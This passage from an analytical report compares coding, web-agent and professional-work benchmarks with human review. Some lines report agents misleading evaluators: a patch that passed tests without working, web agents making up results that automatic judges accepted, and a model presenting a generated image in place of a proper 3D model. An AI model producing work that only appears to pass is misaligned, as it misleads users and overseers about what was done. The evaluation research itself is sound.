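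All four of those patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other code quality problems. One passed the benchmark's tests even though it didn't implement the core function correctly.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several codes. The function worked, and the tests used to check it were thorough. But the code was long-winded, checked its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use a counting function the library already had. The agent also didn't include proper tests or documentation in its patch. METR estimated that fixing the patch would take a person 15 minutes.

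Another patch did not work correctly. Hypothesis generates test data for a given type, and the agent had to add support for type aliases, which are new names for existing types. Users can register their own data generator for an alias, but the agent's code ignored it and always used the underlying type. The tests also caught this mistake.

METR estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original work took. So a patch that nobody would merge as is can still save time, although METR calls these estimates very rough. The sample is also tiny. Even if reviewers would accept half of all passing patches, they would reject all four in a sample this size about 6% of the time.

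### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which the projects' own maintainers reviewed the patches. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR used the failed patches only to check whether the tests reject good work.

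The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress toward being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. They received the patches in waves, with at most one patch per issue in each wave. METR found no sign that reviewers became harsher or more lenient when they saw an issue again.

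Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. This matters because many developers judge human and AI-generated code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept various changes that had already passed automated checks. For refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), 146 respondents rated the AI-generated version lower than the human one, and only 21 rated it higher. METR acknowledges that its reviewers may sometimes have guessed the source from the style of the code.

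### The human baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean a patch is bad, since reviewers differ and a project's standards can change.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{raw acceptance}}{0.68}$$

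A model whose patches the maintainers accept for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%, because its rate is divided by the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. The test scores don't change, because every human patch passes the tests and the divisor is 100%.

Test scores were on average 34.9 points higher than maintainer acceptance before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. These gaps imply that agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So even with the adjustment, roughly four in ten passing patches were not acceptable, a share METR describes as "roughly half".

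The division assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. Let r be the share of passing patches that reviewers accept, a the chance that they accept a good patch and f the chance that they accept a bad one. The share of patches that are really good is then

$$g = \frac{r - f}{a - f}$$

Reviewers accept about 40% of the passing patches (r) and 68% of good patches (a). If they accept no bad patches (f = 0), just under 60% of the passing patches are good. If they accept one bad patch in ten, just over 50% are good.

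METR's margins of error leave out a larger uncertainty, which is in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Reviewers may also have recognized some human patches, since their projects had merged them. That would have raised the baseline and made the gap look bigger.

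The gap remained when METR used a looser standard than the maintainers' final decisions, counting a patch as a success if maintainers rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. By the same standard, the agents' scores were still about half their test scores.

### Why maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers sorted their rejections into three categories: poor code quality, breaking other code, and failing to perform the core function. Each category included patches that had passed the tests.

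A patch can pass the tests without fixing the problem. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes one way this can happen. A user reports a bug in one part of the code, and a similar part has the same bug. If the tests check only the reported part, an agent that repairs only that part will pass them.

The main reason for failure differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that failed at their core function among those that passed. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's patches than of 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 produced a patch whose main fault was code quality. Counting only accepted patches misses this improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality,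 where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
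| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are shaky because METR had to extrapolate from a benchmark that gives human times only as broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and consists mostly of short tasks. But they illustrate a risk for anyone choosing between models, since GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same number of tests, yet the maintainers clearly preferred Sonnet's code.

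### Whether the gap is growing

METR fitted straight lines to the five models' scores by release date. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores did. This difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The difference in yearly growth between test scores and maintainer acceptance mostly disappears, falling to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), when the comparison covers only models that were the best available at their release. This excludes only GPT-5, which came out late in the period with high test scores and low acceptance, and so lowered the end of the trend line for acceptance. The difference also varies by project. Acceptance rose over 20 points a year more slowly than test scores in Sphinx and pytest, but 12.1 points a year faster in scikit-learn.

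The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a bolder conclusion from the same data, that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. It left out one model at a time and predicted that model's acceptance rate from the others. A flat line predicted the missing rates slightly better than a rising one.

The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The average squared errors were 0.0100 for the flat line and 0.0129 for the rising one, so typical errors were about 10 and 11 points. A slope estimated from four models is unstable, and a flat line can easily predict better even when there is real growth. The post correctly notes that its data end with Sonnet 4.5 and can't settle whether newer models are better.

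### One attempt and no feedback

METR says its results don't show a limit on what agents can do. Each agent submitted one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. The human patches in the baseline had already been through review, where developers normally revise their work in response to comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems, such as code that ignores a project's conventions.

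Joel Becker, one of the researchers, also warned against reading too much into the gap. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he thinks even two- to tenfold shortfalls disappear quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is 50 minutes when measured by tests and 8 minutes under human review, a difference of about 2.6 doublings. If Becker's rate applies to time horizons under human review, a model would reach 50 minutes under review about 8 to 16 months after Sonnet 4.5. The gap could remain, because horizons measured by tests would be growing too.

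Some of the study's choices favored the agents. METR removed stray debugging files before the review and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. In its 2025 study, all four passing patches would have needed tests added.

Other conditions could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers had no automated checks, because these no longer work on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. Without the checks, they may have missed bugs or rejected patches they would otherwise have trusted. The issues were also old, and current maintainers may hold the patches to newer standards. The baseline should partly correct for this, because the same effect applies to the human patches.

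A more doubtful assumption is that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. They reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and valid work had failed the tests in only one case. But METR didn't pick those patches at random. It also relied on OpenAI's 2024 filter to remove unfair tests, but OpenAI's later audit found many that the filter had missed. If maintainers would accept 10% of failing patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

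The choice of reviewers also matters. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest, and the Sphinx and pytest figures are each based on one maintainer's judgment. The study didn't include Django, the benchmark's largest source of tasks. METR showed that agents' test scores on its 95 tasks were close to their scores on the full benchmark. This suggests that the tasks were about as hard as the rest, but it doesn't show how strict Django's maintainers would be.

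### Mergeability benchmarks with 2026 models

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to build a reviewer's standard into their grading. They cover newer models, but none repeats METR's experiment, because programs and language models, not maintainers, do the grading.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison because it applies both standards to the same patches. Experts wrote 70 refactoring tasks and a list of requirements for each, such as removing duplicated code and deleting what is no longer needed. A language model checked each patch against the list. If only the tests counted, each of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, would have passed 60–80% of the tasks. The share that met all the essential requirements was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower.

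Refactoring tasks probably exaggerate the gap, because tests mainly check that the program still behaves as before, not whether the code is better organized. On tasks where agents had to write tests, the gap was only 10 to 15 points. The rule that a patch must meet every essential requirement is also strict, like HiL-Bench's rule that an agent must resolve every gap.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as one reason for building the first version of Cognition's benchmark. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and marked some grading criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of them. Such a patch scores zero.

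In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same message either way, but if someone later sends warnings to a different place, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

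Opus 4.8 had the best score at launch, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In the October version, which has larger tasks and more blockers, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Unlike METR's acceptance rates, these scores have no baseline from ordinary human work. Cognition reports that in 80% of the tasks its reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because its auditors had found subtle faults in the original. Some patches that maintainers merged might therefore fail the benchmark.

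*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) grades the original human change as a baseline, using the same quality criteria as for the agents' patches, and discards the task if the human change fails. This removes unreasonable criteria, but it also removes tasks on which competent people disagree about quality. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches, so a similar rule could have removed about a third of the study's tasks.

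For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked engineers to write 100 tasks and graders around the question "would you merge it?" Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't merge rates. Four of the seven models earned full credit in fewer than 4% of their runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose the tasks to be hard for current models. Language models judge less than 1% of the total grade, so the scores reflect completeness and correct behavior much more than style.

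Models that score about the same on one benchmark can score very differently on benchmarks with stricter grading. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored within a point of each other, at 71–72%, on DeepSWE, which grades original tasks by whether the code works. On the researchers' own benchmark, DeepSeek scored about half as much as Opus, and on FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 19.3% to Opus's 45.5%. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so stricter grading may explain only part of the wider gap.

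### What maintainers merge in practice

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects on GitHub had merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests it studied, including many that introduced new warnings from a code checker. METR's reviewers accepted only about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests, but the two rates aren't comparable because developers can discard an agent's bad attempts before anyone else sees them and revise a pull request during review.

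Some pull requests go unmerged for reasons other than bad code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug fixes by five agents and found that failing tests and incomplete fixes were frequent reasons, but so were timing and workflow issues.

Maintainers can also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) ran 30 agent-written performance fixes that projects had merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. Of the 28 fixes whose tests could be checked, 17 came with tests that also passed on the old, slow code.

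## Web agents on a few familiar sites and on a wider sample of live sites

Every agent that attempts a SWE-bench task gets the same code, but websites change constantly, and their owners can block visitors that look like programs. Researchers who test web agents, which work through a browser, therefore have to trade realism against repeatability. In early 2025, agents with reported success rates near 90% on a few well-known sites succeeded 30–61% of the time on a wider sample of sites. The best agents now do very well on that sample, but it also leaves out sites that block them.

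### Saved pages, copies and live sites

Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark with crowdsourced tasks, uses saved web pages. This makes a test easy to repeat, but the agent can only follow the route a human annotator recorded, because the benchmark includes only the pages on that route.

On a working copy of a site, an agent can take any route to complete a task, and it can send an email or place an order without affecting anyone. A program can then check the final state of the site. But modern sites are hard to copy in full, so WebArena, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, has 812 tasks on only five sites. Copies also lack the advertisements, pop-ups and redesigns of the real web.

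Live sites keep those nuisances but rule out other tasks. Researchers can't let an agent buy hundreds of plane tickets, for example. Grading is harder too, because prices and listings change. AssistantBench avoids this problem by asking only for answers that stay the same over time, which excludes questions about today's prices and any task that ends in an action.

Copies of sites aren't necessarily easier for agents than live sites. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports success rates of 67.3% on a revised WebArena, which uses copies, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, the wider live-site benchmark discussed below.

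### WebVoyager and its 15 sites

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 643 tasks across 15 popular live sites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Search. The researchers left out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out). They rewrote some Mind2Web tasks by hand, had GPT-4 generate many more, and checked that the answers were on the sites. One task is to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon.

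Human graders found that the researchers' own agent completed 59.1% of the tasks. Since grading by hand is slow, He and colleagues also had the model GPT-4V judge each run from the agent's answer and screenshots. Its verdicts matched those of human graders on 85.3% of a 300-task sample. A year later, OpenAI and the makers of Browser Use, another web agent, were reporting success rates close to 90%.

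In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested how much skill such a score requires. They built a simple agent that sends one query to Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without using the site any further. It succeeded on 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

Those successes are real, since a user who gets the right price from a Google result has what they asked for. But they don't show that an agent can set filters, fill in forms or use a booking calendar. There was already a sign of this in the original WebVoyager paper, where the agent completed only 30% of 50 live-site tasks from SeeAct, another web agent project.

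### Online-Mind2Web and its 136 sites

For their own benchmark, Xue and colleagues started by checking 650 random Mind2Web tasks. They found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated recorded route. Their final set has 300 tasks on 136 sites:

- 167 original Mind2Web tasks, chosen to be as different from each other as possible
- 24 rewritten Mind2Web tasks
- 34 tasks from an earlier live-site version of Mind2Web
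- 75 new tasks on high-traffic sites

They removed tasks that were ambiguous, no longer worked or were on sites with strong bot protection. The resulting set is much broader than WebVoyager, but it isn't a random sample of what people do online, because choosing tasks for variety gives rare tasks as much weight as common ones.

A task's difficulty rating is based on how many steps a human annotator needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to five steps, the 143 medium ones six to ten, and the 74 hard ones at least 11. Every run began on the site named in the task, and Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google. At least two people graded each run from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

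The table combines these human grades with the breakdown by difficulty from Steel.dev, a site that collects agent scores. Operator's medium and hard figures are calculated from the averages Xue and colleagues report.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 83.1% | about 58% | about 43% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% | 56.3% |
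| SeeAct | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% | 28.0% |

SeeAct dates from early 2024, and three of the five newer agents did no better. This mainly shows that the newer harnesses hadn't added much. It is weaker evidence about progress in models, because SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on GPT-4o.

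The agents also had different step limits. Xue and colleagues stopped the three open-source agents after 25 steps and Claude 3.7 after 50. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and spent up to 44 minutes on difficult ones. Some of Operator's lead may therefore come from being allowed to work for longer than the others.

### How much came from tasks, sites and graders

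The choice of tasks and sites produces a composition effect, while a more lenient grader produces a rate effect. The clearest evidence for the composition effect comes from agents graded by people. The search-only agent fell from 51% on WebVoyager to 22% on Online-Mind2Web, where it solved nearly half of a sample of easy tasks but only 3% of hard ones. The agent that He and colleagues built fell from 59.1% to 30% on the SeeAct tasks. Both drops are about 29 points, and lenient automatic grading can't explain either. The samples were small, though, and a stronger agent might not lose as much.

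Harder tasks may account for the two strongest agents' entire drop in score from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web. Wizwand's *Web Navigation on WebVoyager (test)* lists 87% for the OpenAI model behind Operator and 84.1% for Claude 3.7. On the short, easy tasks in Online-Mind2Web, Operator scored 83.1% and Claude 90.4%, close to their WebVoyager scores.

Browser Use's makers had reported a score of close to 90% on WebVoyager, but the agent completed only 55.4% of the easy tasks, so task difficulty does not explain the gap of about 35 points. The ban on Google or the step limit may explain part of it. Grading is another likely cause, because the makers had used WebVoyager's automatic judge, which reads the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues found that this judge often passed failed runs in which the agent had made up a result.

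The researchers also applied WebVoyager's judging method to their own runs, using GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o disagreed with human graders on 28.7% of Browser Use's runs. Even if every disagreement was a failed run that GPT-4o passed, Browser Use's score would have risen only from 30.0% to 58.7%. By the same calculation, Operator's score would have risen from 61.3% to at most 84.6%. Lenient grading could therefore have raised scores a great deal, but the agreement rates alone don't show how much it did.

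Automatic judges can also be too strict. Xue and colleagues built one called WebJudge, which lists a task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and ignores the agent's final answer. WebJudge scored Operator at 71.8% when it ran on GPT-4o and 58.3% when it ran on o4-mini. *StructAgent* (2026) compared a similar judge with human judgments on 150 runs and found that the judge had wrongly failed 14 and wrongly passed seven. WebJudge's instructions also require the agent to use the site's filters for certain requirements, so it can fail an agent that found the right product through an ordinary search, even though many users wouldn't mind how the agent found it.

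The effect of the sites is hardest to isolate because the two benchmarks differ in both tasks and sites. Success varies a lot between sites. The agent from He and colleagues completed 76.7% of tasks on Google Search but 38.6% on the sports site ESPN. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), OpenAI's agent ranged from 66.7% on a housing site to 91.1% on a jobs site, and a weaker agent, Fara, ranged from 13.3% to 63.9% across ten sites. But the tasks also differed between sites. A clean test would use the same task, such as finding the cheapest blue jacket in a given size, on many sites.

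### Scores in 2026

The best agents now complete almost all of Online-Mind2Web. Yutori's *What's New* (2026) announced in July that the company's Navigator n1.5 had reached 97.3%, after outside reviewers and the benchmark's creators checked the runs. Yutori's own first count was 94.5%. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* reports 97.67% for another agent, Hark Handoff, which completed every easy and hard task and about 95% of the medium ones. Difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs, therefore no longer predicts where the best agents fail.

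Careerflow grades submissions for the official leaderboard and charges developers $3,500 for all 300 runs. The fee gives it a commercial reason to please developers, although several reviewers judge each run. Other high scores, including 97.0% for a newer version of Browser Use, come from the developers' own judges. Steel.dev warns that scores from different judges aren't directly comparable.

The best agents have closed the gap, but some agents that a user might set up have not. In February 2026, *Avenir-Web* set a record of 53.7% for open-source systems. On Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, which no longer adds new models, GPT-5 scored 42.3% in the SeeAct harness and 32.0% in another.

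A customer quoted by OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time across about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association portals, compared with 73–79% for earlier models. That is far more sites than any of these benchmarks cover, but the evidence is a testimonial about one narrow kind of job, and OpenAI chose it for a product launch.

### Longer tasks, rarer actions and different users

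Newer benchmarks cover work that Online-Mind2Web mostly leaves out. Odysseys has 200 long tasks that require an agent to gather and compare information on live sites, and the best agents complete fewer than half. Other new benchmarks have gone back to using fewer sites. Navi-Bench, which Yutori also uses, has 100 tasks on five real sites.

Some actions are rare in web benchmarks. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) labeled the actions required by 15,700 tasks from four benchmarks, including Mind2Web and WebVoyager. Only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging, and none involved uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell. They then built 65 artificial sites that require a wider range of actions. Ten small open models succeeded at 12.4% of the dragging actions on average, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest type. Leading agents may not share this weakness, but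 the older benchmarks require so little dragging that they could hardly reveal it.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) varied the user instead. It used 38 live-site tasks from Odysseys and 36 tasks on copied sites from REAL, another benchmark. Nine models attempted each task once with its original wording and four times with requests from simulated users, including an older person and a busy professional. The agent could ask the user up to five questions. On average, agents met 68.9% of a task's requirements with the original wording and 44.1% with the simulated users' wording.

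Missing information explains less of this drop than it did in the experiments with rewritten SWE-bench issues. Among the runs that scored lower than with the original wording, only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements that the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but got something wrong. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question before acting didn't help, and its completion on the users' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

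The drop somewhat exaggerates how badly the agents served these users. In 11.2% of the lower-scoring runs, the user had asked the agent to stop for a review or leave the last step to them. The agent did so, and the grader marked the task incomplete.

### Sites that block agents

Li, Cao and colleagues dropped 20 candidate tasks, 15 of them because of access problems. Twelve were on live sites that blocked automated visitors or didn't load, and three were on a copied site whose server the researchers couldn't reach. If the 12 live-site tasks had been kept and every model had scored zero on them, average completion with the original wording would have been about 59% instead of 68.9%. This is close to a worst case, because a site that fails to load one day may load the next.

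Online-Mind2Web continues to lose tasks in the same way. According to the update log on Hugging Face's *Online-Mind2Web* page, its maintainers replaced 36 tasks (12% of the benchmark) in November 2025 because they no longer worked or were on sites with CAPTCHAs. The replacements are on sites that agents can reach and are meant to be about as difficult.

Removing tasks that no agent can complete raises a strong agent's score more than a weak one's. If researchers drop 20 such tasks from a set of 300, an agent that completes 75 tasks goes from 25% to about 26.8%, while one that completes 270 goes from 90% to about 96.4%.

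Removing outdated tasks makes a benchmark score a more accurate predictor of success in real use, because nobody will ask an agent to book a flight for a date that has passed. But people will still ask for things on sites that block agents, so removing those tasks makes the score too high. If one request in ten led to a blocked site and the agent had no way around it, a success rate of 97.3% would fall to 87.6%.

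Agents can also have better access to sites in ordinary use than in a test. An agent working in someone's own browser may already be logged in, and the user can solve a CAPTCHA and let it continue. Counting every blocked task as a failure would make that agent look worse than it is.

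## Professional work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's own tasks

Most Online-Mind2Web tasks take a person ten steps or fewer, and most bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified take less than an hour. Employers and clients usually pay for larger pieces of work, which researchers have sampled in several ways. OpenAI asked experienced professionals to write tasks based on their jobs. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought finished projects from freelancers. Epoch AI tested agents on the work of its own staff.

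The choice of sample made an enormous difference. GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals on OpenAI's benchmark but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

### GDPval: tasks written by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations that account for the most wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

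To decide which occupations were mainly digital, GDPval used GPT-4o to label the tasks listed for each one in a US government database. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. Up to 40% of a qualifying job can therefore be work that GDPval doesn't test. The benchmark has about 30 tasks for every occupation, regardless of how many people work in it.

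The task writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The writers based both on work they had done in their jobs. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average, with revisions between rounds. A typical task would take a professional about seven hours.

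Patwardhan and colleagues left out of GDPval work that depends on communication with other people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The requests are precise and include the full context. OpenAI's filter for SWE-bench discarded unclear tasks, while GDPval's reviewers could have them rewritten. In both cases, the agent gets clearer instructions than many users would give it.

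In GDPval, an expert in the task's occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabeled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the launch results, each model attempted 220 of the 1,320 tasks three times, and three experts graded every attempt. The blinding was imperfect because models' outputs have recognizable traits, such as Grok's name sometimes appearing in its own work.

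Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result when GDPval launched. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. The better of two documents can still need corrections, so this figure is not the share of deliverables that were ready to use. Two experts comparing the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

Some of the remaining failures were easy to prevent. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A general prompt to check its work, partly by looking at images of the finished pages, eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

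According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Its author, Anson Ho, observed that AI's economic effects were still muted. He attributed this mismatch to the need for benchmarks to be quick and repeatable, which restricts them to "clean" tasks with a definite end.

### The Remote Labor Index: projects bought from freelancers

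For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used work that people had already finished. They started with the 64 job categories on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that didn't suit a standard test. For instance, they removed local photography because it requires physical work, and improving a website's search ranking because the results take time to appear. They also excluded back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser.

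They then advertised in each of the remaining 43 categories for freelancers willing to sell samples of past work. They recruited 358 people, collected 550 projects and paid $41 per project on average. They added some unusual kinds of work from outside Upwork, with the creators' permission. During review, they dropped projects that required interaction with people or used file formats that evaluators couldn't open. The final benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories.

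Each project includes the brief, the input files and the deliverable the professional produced. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

Excluding jobs that involve dealing with people probably raises agents' scores, but excluding back-end programming removes work they are good at. Buying finished work also biases the sample, because it leaves out projects that clients canceled halfway. Freelancers chose which samples to offer and may have picked jobs that went well. That would give the benchmark clearer briefs than usual, but also better human work for the agents to match.

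Evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and judge whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97.5% of deliverables at random would agree 95% of the time.

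When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent completed six of its 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that newer models do much better.

| Model | Share of projects completed | Equivalent number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
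| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three models also had a better setup. They could click and type in more than 30 professional applications on a Linux desktop, with up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor when they needed one. A separate "critic" agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The budget was $50 per project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. We can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models and how much from the setup.

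*AI打工大排行*, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects the model attempted before US export controls interrupted the evaluation. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. With 240 projects, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about five points either way, due to chance in which projects the benchmark includes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects.

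### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 is the clearest case because it has a result on both benchmarks. Parity on GDPval means that graders preferred its work about as often as the professional's. If a tenth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were similar to GDPval tasks, and clients would accept GPT-5.2's work on half of those, those projects alone would give it a score of 5%, twice its actual score.

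The benchmarks may contain almost entirely different kinds of work, which would make the gap mostly a composition effect. Or GPT-5.2 may do much worse on similar work under the Remote Labor Index's conditions, which would be a rate effect. Both are probably true to some extent, since the freelance projects include data analysis and administration as well as design.

**Task length** is the most obvious difference, but it doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. The average freelance project took a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and a longer project has more places to go wrong. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a professional, agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Transcribing a piece of music may be quick for a skilled person but too hard for current models, and a model can finish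 some digital art in minutes that would take an artist hours. Length could still matter among projects of the same type.

**File types and tools** probably explain more. GDPval includes some design files, audio and video, but Mazeika and colleagues say it mostly tests tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Much of their own benchmark is 3D modeling, architecture, animation and audio. For much of this work, an agent has to operate graphical software and notice when the result looks wrong. Ho's article cites a METR finding that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for METR's main set of tasks.

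One freelance project required a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photos and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image, but it had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the image was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the image might not have noticed the problem until a builder needed the model.

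Both benchmarks give the agent context for each task, so context can't explain much of the difference between them. GDPval's task writers put it in the request. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers provided the brief and input files, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. As a result, neither benchmark tests the work of finding out what the client wants.

**The grading standards** of both benchmarks count a tie with the human professional as a success, but each is more lenient than the other in one respect. The Remote Labor Index's wording lets evaluators accept work slightly worse than the professional's if a client would still take it, while in GDPval such work loses the comparison. But GDPval's graders only choose between deliverables, so an agent can win with a document that no client would accept if the human's is worse.

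Results also depend on how carefully the grader inspects the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge greatly overrated newer models' work.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The projects were the same, so this is entirely a rate effect from the grading. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge overrated the work because, like the agents, it was weak at using professional software and so missed faults like the fake bathroom picture.

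The selection of projects limits what we can conclude from either benchmark about work in general. GDPval covers the largest digital occupations, while the Remote Labor Index covers jobs that clients give to freelancers. A company that has an accountant but no animator will probably hire a freelancer for the animation, so freelance work may contain more specialized production than ordinary office work. Neither sample shows what people ask agents to do, and finding that out would require logs of real sessions.

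In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should not choose domains by their share of GDP, because the most capable models are too expensive for many tasks. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This is a reasonable way to track the value of the best models, but an employer in real estate, which they deliberately excluded, would learn little from it.

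### The cost of missing context

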